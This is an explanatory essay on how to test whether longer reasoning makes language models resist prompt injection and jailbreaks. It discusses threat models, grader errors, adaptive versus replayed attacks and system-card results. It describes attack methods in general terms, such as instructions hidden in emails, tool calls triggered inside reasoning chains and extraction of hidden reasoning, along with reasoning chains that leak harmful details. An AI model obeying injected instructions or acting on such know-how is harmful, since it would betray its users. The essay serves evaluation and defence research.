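In tests on newer models, longer reasoning does not consistently help against prompt injection. The clearest comparisons come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' capabilities and safety. HackerNoon describes results for Claude Opus 4.6, *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes tests of two other models operating a computer, and VentureBeat covers Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent.

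| Model and test | Attack success, less or no extended thinking | Attack success, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, injection benchmark | 14.8% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, with safeguards | 0% | 0.5% |

Reasoning helped in one case, coincided with a substantially higher attack success rate in another, and made almost no difference in the other two. In those two cases, the attack success rates were so low that extra reasoning could hardly reduce them.

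Two attack studies also disagree on whether more reasoning makes models harder to attack. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded in 19.4% of attempts at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning on thinking made Alibaba's Qwen-Flash more vulnerable in nearly all scenarios. Attackers can also exploit long reasoning directly, as in a jailbreak study that Fortune (2025) covered.

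A higher attack success rate with thinking on may not contradict the OpenAI results. An agent may need some reasoning to carry out a complicated injected instruction, just as o1 needed it to multiply an answer by seven. A tester who tries only two settings can't tell whether the success rate would fall again with more compute. But the rate for GPT-5.6-Terra fell only slightly, while Zaremba and colleagues reached near-zero rates on tasks with exact rules.

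The choice of model matters much more than the amount of reasoning. In browser tests with thinking on and no safeguards, VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. Greater capability does not fully explain such gaps. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyzed the public prompt injection contest on 13 models, found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training method than on its capability.

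## Stating the claim: what the attacker can do and what counts as success

No experiment can refute the claim that "reasoning makes this model more robust." If an attack succeeds, a defender can always reply that the attacker had unrealistic access or too many tries, or that the model's answer was harmless. The first step of a test is therefore to write down a claim that could turn out to be false. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) starts its five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards similarly, by asking developers to state what the safeguards must achieve.

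### A claim that an attack can refute

Suppose a developer has an assistant that summarizes a user's inbox and can also send email. The developer believes that longer reasoning protects it against instructions hidden in incoming messages. A testable version of this belief could look like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Task | Summarize the day's messages in each of 100 test inboxes |
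| Rule | Send nothing to an address the user has not named |
| What the attacker knows | How the assistant works, including its standing instructions |
| What the attacker sees | Only the emails that the assistant sends to the attacker |
| What the attacker controls | The text of one incoming message, up to 1,000 words |
| Budget | 50 tries per inbox |
| Success | A message from the assistant reaches the attacker's address |
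| Prediction | Raising the reasoning limit from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens at least halves the number of inboxes on which the attacker succeeds |

If an attacker who keeps to these limits succeeds on 40 inboxes at the lower setting and 35 at the higher one, that result counts against the prediction. Without the entry on the number of tries, the developer could have stopped after the first failed attack and declared the assistant safe.

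*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) divides black-box access into two levels. At the lower level the attacker sees only the output text, and at the higher level also the model's scores, which are the probabilities it gave to the possible tokens. Scores are useful because they can show which of two failed attempts came closer to working. For a reasoning model, the claim also has to state whether the attacker can read the reasoning chain, as anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can.

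The limits on what the attacker controls can decide the result. In one white-box test, Zaremba and colleagues let the attacker replace words with arbitrary lists of numbers, fed directly into the model. The attack soon succeeded almost every time when there was no cap on the size of these numbers, but with a cap, longer reasoning helped the model resist the attack in nearly all tasks.

An attacker can also control how much the model reasons. Some models let users set the reasoning effort, so a user attempting a jailbreak can pick the weakest setting. An attacker who writes a prompt injection can't change the settings, but the injected text may still influence how long the model reasons. The claim should therefore specify whether "more compute" means the amount requested or the amount the model used.

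The attacker's budget also needs a unit. Zaremba and colleagues used different units for different attacks, and nobody can convert 25 tries into a number of injections on a web page. A result measured in one unit therefore provides little evidence about a claim stated in another.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

The tester should assume that the attacker knows the email assistant's standing instructions, even though few real attackers would. Testers of image defenses assume the same kind of knowledge, a custom that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 treatise on military cryptography. Nasr and colleagues explain that the test should measure how strong the defense is, and an attacker without this knowledge may fail even against a weak defense.

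Secrecy may also provide little protection. One defense that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on attackers not knowing a hidden prompt. Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defense and 95% with it.

A hidden reasoning chain is a secret too. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Both models did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Even this low rate matters when the secret is something like a password, which an attacker needs to see only once.

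One can object that Kerckhoffs's assumption exaggerates everyday risk, because most attackers know less about the system than it assumes. A developer can answer this by also testing the model against a less informed attacker and reporting both results. The result for the less informed attacker holds only until the design leaks.

Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker ample computing power. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can beat a defense in 24 hours, the defense is not secure the way encryption is. A claim about reasoning still needs an attack budget, because it compares two settings. With unlimited tries, attackers might reach 100% success at both, even if one is much harder to attack.

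### Counting the reasoning chain as output

Wu and colleagues' experiments show how much the results depend on the definition of success. When they judged only the final answers of 12 open models, longer reasoning helped against prompt injection and prompt extraction. They then judged only the reasoning chains, and counted a failure whenever a chain contained the forbidden material, regardless of the final answer.

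The result reversed. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B, one of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, resisted about 90% of prompt injections with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens but fewer than 20% with 16,000. Its resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and the models' resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

#### The bound

Wu and colleagues explain this with a short argument. Let L be the number of tokens in the chain, and let pᵢ be the probability that token i is unsafe, given that all the tokens before it were safe. The whole chain is safe only if every token is, so

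Pr(no unsafe token) = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − p_L)

If the risk at each step is at least p, then no factor is larger than 1 − p, and therefore

Pr(at least one unsafe token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

Suppose p is one in 10,000. A chain of 100 tokens then has at least a 1% chance of containing an unsafe token. The chance is at least 9.5% for a chain of 1,000 tokens and at least 80% for a chain of 16,000.

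The mathematics is correct, but the assumption that the risk never falls below p is doubtful. A model may be most likely to repeat a hidden instruction early on, while it reviews its input, and much less likely once it has decided to ignore the instruction. If the risk were 0.0001 per token for the first 1,000 tokens and zero after that, the total risk would stay at 9.5% however long the chain became.

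R1-Qwen-14B failed in about 10% of cases with 100 tokens. If the risk per token were constant, only about 20% of chains would still be safe after 1,500 tokens, and practically none after 16,000. If anywhere near 20% were still safe after 16,000 tokens, the risk per token would have to fall as the chain goes on.

The argument also relies on comparing longer and shorter versions of the same chain. This fits the experiment by Wu and colleagues, who cut chains off at a limit or forced them to continue. But when a user asks for more effort, a model may reason differently from the first sentence onward, so the longer chain may not contain everything in the shorter one.

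#### When unsafe reasoning does harm

An unsafe passage in the chain is not always a successful attack. In the prompt injection test, the injected instructions were harmless questions, such as what books are mainly made of. If the chain mentioned paper, the model would apparently have failed the test even if it decided to ignore the question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such mentions matter little in practice, because a prompt injection attacker usually wants to change the final output. The steepest fall in robustness they report, from 90% to below 20%, therefore has the least practical significance.

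Whether the chain itself can do harm depends on the attacker's goal and on who can read it.

| Attacker's goal | Hidden chain | Visible chain |
|---|---|---|
| Change the final answer | No harm from the chain alone | No harm from the chain alone |
| Learn a secret | Harm only if the attacker extracts the chain | Harm as soon as the secret appears |
| Get forbidden information | Harm only if the attacker extracts the chain | Harm if the details are usable |
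| Make an agent act | Harm if software carries out commands in the chain | Harm if software carries out commands in the chain |

The third goal is a real concern for open models. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, includes a case in which someone asked Qwen3-8B how to get around a drug test. The model refused in its answer, but its reasoning chain had already given detailed methods. *Chain of Risk* (2026) calls this pattern a "leak" and notes that filtering the final answer would not remove it. To detect leaks, the study grades the chain and the answer separately, using 20 safety principles and a severity scale from 1 to 5.

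Hiding the reasoning chain does not help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call software tools from within the chain. They hid instructions in the models' input, each meant to trigger a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe calls when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but made them in about 13% of cases when the limit was 8,000.

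This is the most worrying of their results, because an email sent in the middle of a reasoning chain can't be recalled if the model later decides against it. But the evidence is preliminary. The models had no built-in ability to use tools while reasoning, and a chain of 100 tokens may leave little room for a tool call, so the perfect score at the lowest limit may be partly due to the model running out of space. For an agent, the claim should count every action the software carries out, wherever in the text the model requested it.

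### Rules that leave room for argument

The email assistant's rule is easy to check because a message either reaches the attacker's address or doesn't. In one of Zaremba and colleagues' prompt injection tests, the attacker wanted the model to output a particular word, and the model that graded the results agreed with human evaluators every time. For the misuse prompts, even the human evaluators often disagreed with one another.

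The misuse prompts are also where extra compute made little difference against the adaptive attacker. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies. The grader compared each answer with the original request, but the model had seen only the attacker's rewritten version, and the attacker typically tried removing any sign of bad intent early on.

Zaremba and colleagues give an example from a related test in which the model explained in general terms how people plagiarize, for instance by copying text without naming the source. The grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it.

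If this explanation is right, the grader could have hidden a real improvement. Suppose that for 90 of 100 requests, the grader wrongly flags the answer to a harmless rewording, and that genuine violations on the other ten fall from eight to two as the model reasons longer. The measured attack success rate would fall only from 98% to 92%, even though the model had become a quarter as likely to break its rules.

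The opposite reading is that the attacker did what a real one would do. Someone who wants information for a crime doesn't care whether the developer's policy permits the answer, and an obvious way to get the information is to find a version of the request that the policy allows. On this view, the grader was right to compare the answer with the original request, and the result shows a weakness that more reasoning does not fix.

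One of the two readings is that the model follows its policy, and the other is that a determined person cannot get useful help from it. More reasoning could make the first true and leave the second false, because a model can follow a permissive policy perfectly and still give that help.

Zaremba and colleagues' data do not settle either claim. They based their explanation on a closer look at sample answers, and the plagiarism example suggests that some "successful" attacks gave the attacker nothing useful. People who know the policy could test the first claim by grading the same answers against it, and experts could test the second by judging whether the answers would help somebody carry out the original request. Until somebody does this, the misuse results are not evidence that reasoning helps against an attacker who rewrites requests.

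Testers should make such decisions before they see the results. Otherwise a developer can reclassify any embarrassing answer as permitted, and no result can refute the claim.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, measured how much later decisions can change a result. Claude Opus 5 had sorted 900 answers to jailbreak attempts into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. Some answers addressed the opposite of the request, such as how to protect card data instead of how to steal it. Counting these as evasions rather than refusals raised the share of answers that were not refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two further decisions, this raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, with no change in the answers.

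The share of compliant answers barely changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%. The attack success rate for the same 900 answers is 59% if every answer except a refusal counts as success, and 22% if only compliant answers count.

### Graders that miss successes and graders that invent them

When a language model grades the answers, let s be the share of successful attacks that the grader flags, f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, and t the true attack success rate. The measured rate is then

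m = s · t + f · (1 − t)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a grader with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Under this grader, a model that resisted every attack would appear to fail 30% of the time, and one that always gave in would appear to fail 90%.

Real graders make both kinds of error. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the verdicts of four graders with the majority verdicts of human labelers on 596 model outputs. One grader was HarmBench's classifier, which was trained for this job, and the others were small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to grade. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful, and recall is another name for s. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

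| Grader | Precision | Recall | Share of outputs flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

A tester could report an attack success rate of 53% or 3% from the same outputs. Gao did not tune the instructions to the general-purpose models, which may explain part of their poor recall.

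#### Missed successes

Bin Safi found an extreme case of the same error. Llama-3.1-8B graded 900 answers and labeled none of them compliant, while the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled 128 compliant. The two graders still agreed on 78% of the answers because most were clear refusals. A grader that labeled every answer a refusal would have agreed with the reference about 72% of the time.

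The likely cause was the wording of the grading instructions, which described evasive answers partly by their style. Some attacks led the model to give harmful answers in that same style, and the smaller graders apparently judged by style and labeled these answers evasive. Bin Safi suggests publishing how often each grader used each label, a check that takes no extra work. Zero compliant answers next to 180 evasive ones, for instance, should prompt somebody to read the evasive ones.

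Better graders differed less, though still by a factor of about two to three. The reference grader probably missed successes too. On samples from two sets of 900 answers, human labelers found compliance rates of 27% and 28%, while the reference grader found 17% and 15% on the same items. The samples were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

#### False alarms

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found errors in the other direction. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models, had one grader select the outputs it considered harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of these. People labeled only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. Four other graders, given a sample with equal numbers of outputs that people had labeled harmful and not harmful, did little better than chance at telling them apart.

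One of the four was the HarmBench classifier, which had been right 90% of the time in Gao's test. On one set of outputs in Schwinn and colleagues' test, it was right 45% of the time. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests used different outputs. Gao used the collection that HarmBench's creators had assembled to validate this classifier, while Schwinn and colleagues used only outputs that another grader had already flagged, which left out easy refusals. Their figures therefore overstate how often graders are wrong overall, and don't cover harmful outputs that the first grader missed. They still matter, because an attack success rate depends on how graders judge borderline outputs.

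False alarms also accumulate when an attacker gets many tries. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the grader flags any of them. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly credit this attack with a false success. On one model, it appeared to be the best attack, but it was the worst once Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

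An automated search can exploit the grader without anybody intending it to. Nasr and colleagues describe a search that found models tend to repeat a string if the input already contains it many times. Exploiting this tendency earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defense. Graders can also be manipulated deliberately. Gao got all four graders to change correct verdicts on text whose harmful content stayed the same.

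#### Panels of graders

Using several graders helps if their errors are independent. In that case, three graders that are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time by majority vote. But Schwinn and colleagues found that safety graders tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging the graders' scores did not clearly match human ratings, and on several kinds of request the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Disagreement among graders is still a useful sign that an answer needs human review, but agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

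### Correcting the measured rate

If people label a sample of the answers, the tester can estimate s and f and solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

t = (m − f) / (s − f)

Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision. In Gao's data, this works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the 8% rate slightly and can't raise it, because precision doesn't account for successes the grader misses.

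The full correction accounts for both errors, but it doesn't make a very poor grader usable. Qwen2.5-3B flagged 6% of the harmful outputs and 0.6% of the harmless ones, so s − f is only about 0.05. Dividing by it turns an error of one percentage point in the measured rate into an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate.

For a claim about reasoning, the greater danger is a grader whose accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives a general example that applies here. Suppose longer reasoning makes a model slightly easier to attack, raising the true attack success rate from 63% to 65%. The grader wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successful at both reasoning lengths, but it catches 90% of successful attacks after short reasoning and 87% after long reasoning.

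| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 63% | 65% |
| Successful attacks flagged | 90% | 87% |
| Failed attacks flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Measured attack success rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The model has become less robust, but its measured robustness has improved slightly. Testing more requests would not help, since the error is in the grading. That error could differ between models if, for example, a model that reasons longer adds more caveats to the same harmful content, since some graders judge by style. Schwinn and colleagues also found that a grader's accuracy depended on which model had written the answers.

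The remedy is to have people label answers from both settings and to estimate the grader's errors separately for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of error rates for several models without a good reason, and warns that in a close comparison even a small remaining bias can make the wrong model appear better. The labeled sample should include answers that the grader did *not* flag, because any successful attacks it missed will be among them.

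Human checks are worth the effort when an attack appears to succeed, because one confirmed success can refute a strong claim. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. In their public contest, a program checked whether each attack had worked. It was sometimes wrong, so human judges ruled on appeals.

Human labelers also make mistakes and disagree. When two of Bin Safi's labelers rated the same answers, they agreed 85% of the time on one set and 79% on another. Rando and colleagues point out that a non-expert may be unable to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Schwinn and colleagues avoided that problem by asking their labelers to judge only whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This definition suits a claim about whether the model follows its rules, but it would overstate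 how much help an attacker can get.

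## Measuring what the reasoning itself adds

A reasoning model may resist attacks because of something other than its reasoning. It may be larger than the model it replaced, have better safety training or refuse more requests. The second step of a test is therefore to change the reasoning and keep everything else the same.

### What else changes along with the reasoning

Comparing two models can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test, but the two models also differ in training.

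The effects of safety training are hard to separate from those of reasoning because developers often introduce both at once, as OpenAI did with its o-series. Zaremba and colleagues dealt with this by mainly using artificial rules, such as ignoring everything in a marked span of text. Following such a rule doesn't require knowledge of OpenAI's policies, though training may still have taught the model to disregard text that tries to overrule an instruction.

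Testing the same weights with reasoning on and off keeps training and size constant. But the result applies only to that model, because training may determine what a model does with extra reasoning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, teaches a model to go through safety rules in its reasoning. To find out whether reasoning would help without such training, a developer would need to test models trained with and without it, each with reasoning on and off.

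More refusals can also look like robustness, even if, as with GPT-OSS-20B, the model refuses harmless requests more often too.

Reasoning also improves performance on ordinary inputs, and some of that improvement may carry over to attacked ones. In the photograph tests by McDonald and colleagues, none of the five models gained noticeably more from reasoning on altered photographs than on unaltered ones, so a general improvement in classifying images could explain all the gains.

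Finally, a model may not use the amount of compute that the tester requested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 corrects such an error. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests Anthropic's models, had labeled some earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" ("thinking" is Anthropic's word for reasoning). A change in the default settings had turned thinking on in those runs, so both sides of the published comparisons used thinking.

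Testers should therefore record the length of every reasoning chain but group results by the reasoning level they requested, because grouping by actual length can mislead. Zaremba and colleagues found that, at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. A confusing input might both lengthen the chain and make the attack work, so this doesn't show that the reasoning did harm.

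Their plots for the adaptive attacker could have the opposite error. They show the compute used over a whole run of up to 25 attempts. If this is the total compute, a run in which the attacker keeps failing will show more compute simply because the run lasts longer.

### The comparisons to run

A tester needs at least three settings for the same weights: no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning. A model trained to reason may do unusually badly when it has to answer without reasoning, which would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Comparing short with long reasoning avoids this problem, and it is the only option for some new models. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 only with thinking on, because its API offers no way to turn thinking off.

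Each setting also needs a score on harmless tasks, including some that look like attacks. For example, a colleague might send the email assistant a message asking for a file that the user has told it to send. If longer reasoning makes the assistant ignore every request in an email, it will do better under attack and worse on this task.

Even if reasoning makes a model more robust, another use of the same compute might help more. The tester should therefore also try alternatives with equal compute, such as a filter, which is a separate model that checks incoming text for hidden instructions. Comparing only against the undefended model is not enough here, although that comparison revealed weaknesses in several of the test-time image defenses re-tested in 2022.

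Another way to use the compute is to have the model answer many times with little reasoning and take a majority vote. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of short answers, and one long answer uses as much compute as 15 short ones. If each of the 15 has an independent 40% risk, the attack succeeds on most of them only 21% of the time. But if the attack always works on 40% of the tasks and never on the others, voting changes nothing. If the risks are independent but above one half, voting increases the overall risk, for example from 60% to 79%.

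### Replayed and re-tuned attacks

The easiest way to overestimate the benefit of reasoning is to tune an attack against the model at one compute level and replay it at another. The attack may depend on weaknesses that exist only at the first level. If it fails at the second level, a different attack might still work there.

Let S(a, c) be the success rate of attack a at compute level c. The benefit of reasoning against the best attacker is

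[largest S(a, none) over all a] − [largest S(a, long) over all a]

A replay takes the attack a₀ that works best without reasoning and measures

S(a₀, none) − S(a₀, long)

The first terms are equal, but S(a₀, long) can't exceed the largest S(a, long), so the replay never understates the benefit. It overstates the benefit whenever another attack works better than a₀ against long reasoning.

The numbers in this example are invented:

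| Setup | Attack | Attack success rate, by task |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Tuned for this setup | 40% |
| Long reasoning | Same attack, replayed | 8% |
| Long reasoning | Re-tuned for this setup | 31% |
| No reasoning, plus a filter of equal cost | Re-tuned for this setup | 30% |

Under the replayed attack, reasoning appears to lower the success rate by 32 points. Re-tuning the attack shrinks that reduction to 9 points, and the filter achieves a 10-point reduction on the same budget. A developer who saw only the first two rows would conclude that reasoning stops four fifths of attacks.

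The tester should also try the re-tuned attack on the model without reasoning. If it succeeds on 45% of tasks against that model, the first search was too weak, and the gain from reasoning is 14 percentage points rather than 9.

Detecting small differences also requires many tasks. With a separate random sample for each setup, about 225 tasks per setup would put the 9-point gain two standard errors above zero. Distinguishing 31% from 30% would require about 17,000 per setup. Using the same tasks in every setup usually lowers these numbers.

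*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker for each target model, then compares versions with and without a defense. The trained attacker makes eight attempts on each of 108 examples that it did not see in training. A tester could use the same design to test reasoning by treating each compute level as a separate target.

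The difference can be large for other defenses too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones against every type of defense it tested.

Re-tuning is hardest where the model is most robust, because the search may never find a successful attack to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents, ran into this problem and did not count the failed searches as evidence of robustness. Starting the search from attacks that work at a lower compute level may help.

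The experiments in the OpenAI study differ in how well they avoid replay. The attacker with 25 tries responds to the model at the compute level being tested, so its failures on the arithmetic tasks are fairly good evidence that reasoning adds robustness. The white-box attack that replaced words with lists of numbers is weaker evidence, because Zaremba and colleagues tuned it on reasoning chains from a mixture of compute levels and then tested the result at each level. For the human red-teamers, the number of attempts needed to find a new jailbreak is more informative than how well old jailbreaks transferred.

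McDonald and colleagues reran their white-box image attack at every compute level, but the extra "compute" was repeated text in the prompt rather than reasoning. With a limit of 16/255 per pixel, fooling FARE took an average of 18.8 steps without the added text and 27.2 with five copies of it. The text slowed the attack but did not stop it. If the attacker's budget is large enough, a benefit may appear only in the effort the attack takes, so testers should report that effort alongside the success rate.

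### System cards with reasoning on and off

Anthropic's system card of September 2026 gives corrected results for two models with thinking on and off. The models were tested with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic's filters against prompt injection were off. In the table, each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

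| Test and model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker, Opus 5 | 3.61% (29 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) |
| Coding, older attacker, Sonnet 5 | 0.15% (4 of 40) | 0.30% (7 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 84.94% (40 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 | 40.30% (40 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 3.57% (4 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
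| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 4.86% (7 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |

In the coding tests, the apparent effect of thinking depends on the attacker. Thinking seems to help Opus 5 slightly and harm Sonnet 5 against the older attacker, but both effects seem to reverse direction against the stronger one. Gray Swan trained the older attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so those results are replays. Anthropic doesn't report re-tuning the stronger attacker for each thinking setting either.

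The number of attempts matters as well. Thinking halved the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Sonnet 5, but after 200 attempts the attacker had still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Thinking helped both models in the computer-use tests, but those tests had only 14 scenarios. With thinking, successful attack attempts against Opus 5 fell from about 100 across four scenarios to five in a single scenario, so a few scenarios account for the whole difference.

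The Opus 5 coding results are also confounded because a safeguard sends requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the answers. It gave none of the answers in the Sonnet 5 results, so Sonnet 5 is the cleaner comparison.

The same card allows a rough comparison with a filter that checks what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. Against the stronger coding attacker, adding the filter to Opus 5 without thinking cut the attack success rate per attempt from 84.94% to 17.00%, while thinking did not help. For Sonnet 5, the filter cut the rate only from 40.30% to 37.51%, and thinking helped much more. The computer-use tests showed the reverse, with thinking helping Opus 5 more and the filter helping Sonnet 5 more. These comparisons don't hold compute equal, but they give no reason to assume that reasoning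 is generally the better use of it.

Earlier system cards show that attacks succeed much more often when attackers can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent, with thinking on and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 offers less to compare because, according to VentureBeat, it covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, so its results are for static attacks.

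Benchmarks that replay old attacks also have a problem, because a model's score depends partly on whether the attacks were designed for it. Gray Swan built one from attacks submitted to its public contests. Anthropic notes that models targeted in those contests usually do worse on it, because people tailored the attacks to them, so it reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores still come from attacks designed for other models.

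### The safetywashing objection

Ren and colleagues (2024) warn against "safetywashing," or presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Zaremba and colleagues discuss an objection based on this work, that calling extra reasoning a defense could be safetywashing because extra reasoning makes models better at most things.

Their main reply is that models with more initial training had not been more robust on similar tests, but the evidence for this is mixed. They also cite Howe and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models tend to be modestly more robust, though not reliably. Greater capability from reasoning might also make models more robust even if greater capability from initial training doesn't.

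The arithmetic results are a better answer to the objection. Adding two-digit numbers is so easy for o1-preview that better arithmetic can hardly explain why longer reasoning made attacks fail. The model got better at following the rule about ignoring the marked text. That could also be called a capability, and a defense against prompt injection needs it.

Zaremba and colleagues add that developers can increase reasoning just for high-stakes tasks, which they can't do with initial training. This is a practical advantage whatever the gain is called, but filters have it too, since developers can turn them on just for those tasks.

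## Aiming the attack at the reasoning

If long reasoning makes good attacks harder to find, even a re-tuned attack will succeed less often against a model that is as easy to fool as before. The third step of a test is therefore to design the attack around the reasoning chain, just as attackers of image defenses had to work around rounding, randomness and loops.

### An analogy with obfuscated gradients

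The three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image defenses each have a possible counterpart in a reasoning model.

| Problem in image defenses | Counterpart in a reasoning model | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients: the output jumps | The model picks one token at a time, and no gradient passes through the choice | Attack a similar model that reasons without words |
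| Stochastic gradients: each run differs | Each run draws a different chain | Average over more chains and see whether the attack improves |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients: the loop is long | It is hard to tell which of thousands of tokens decided the outcome | Start from partway through a recorded chain, so that fewer steps remain |

This is only an analogy. If it holds, attacks fail more often against longer chains because the search is harder, and a better search would remove much of the apparent benefit of reasoning.

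The third row is the weakest. In an image purifier, the gradient must pass through every round of the loop, but a language model can attend to the prompt whenever it writes a token. If the attacker holds the chain fixed, the gradient therefore has a short route from the answer to the attacker's text.

Blocked gradients also can't explain why attacks that use no gradients fail. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, the attacker with 25 tries worked only from descriptions of the model's responses, and it too did worse against longer reasoning. Randomness in the model's reasoning can still mislead such an attacker, because a good attempt may fail by chance.

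#### Models that reason without words

Some experimental models reason in lists of numbers, feeding their internal state back in without choosing a token. This *latent* reasoning is continuous, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with ordinary ones on school math problems. The white-box attacker put five tokens before each problem, chosen to make a particular wrong answer more likely.

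| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy, original problems | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Text | 40.67% | 25.33% |
| CODI, based on Llama-3.2-1B | Latent | 56.00% | 3.89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Text | 77.33% | 61.44% |
| CoLaR, based on the DeepSeek model | Latent | 27.33% | 0.22% |

The text models kept 62% and 79% of their original accuracy, while the latent models kept 7% and 1%. If the analogy holds, we should expect a gap like this, because only the text chains block the gradient. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the latent states, which changed sharply under attack. A second experiment partly supports their view. They put irrelevant sentences containing numbers in front of the problems, an attack that needs no gradients, and the latent models were again more vulnerable, so blocked gradients can't be the whole explanation.

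A transfer test could help separate the two explanations. It would use the tokens that fooled CODI to attack the Llama model that CODI is based on. If many of them worked, the text chain had been hiding a weakness from the original attack. If few worked, the result would be harder to interpret, because the two models may have different weaknesses.

#### Whether long chains dampen an attack

A longer chain might also weaken the effect of the attacker's change, which would be a real gain in robustness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, tried to prove this. They treat reasoning as a repeated calculation in which each step reads both the previous state and the input. If the attacker moves the input by a distance δ, the state after K steps changes by at most

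( A·γᴷ + C·(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) ) · δ

Here γ is the share of a change in the state that can survive each step, C is how strongly a change in the input can affect each step, and A is how strongly it affects the first step. They assume γ is less than 1 and conclude that longer reasoning dampens the change but can't eliminate it.

The bound does stay above zero, but it doesn't show any dampening. In their model, the first step starts from the same state with or without the attack, so A can't be larger than C, and the bound rises with the number of steps. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, it is 1.5δ after one step and 1.75δ after two, and approaches 2δ. Each step removes part of the earlier disturbance, but it also takes in the altered input again.

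In their experiments, answers did vary less with more reasoning steps. However, they collected the different prompt wordings from tools that improve prompts, so the result is little evidence of how much answers would vary under an attacker who searches for the worst wording.

### Attack success as a sum over chains

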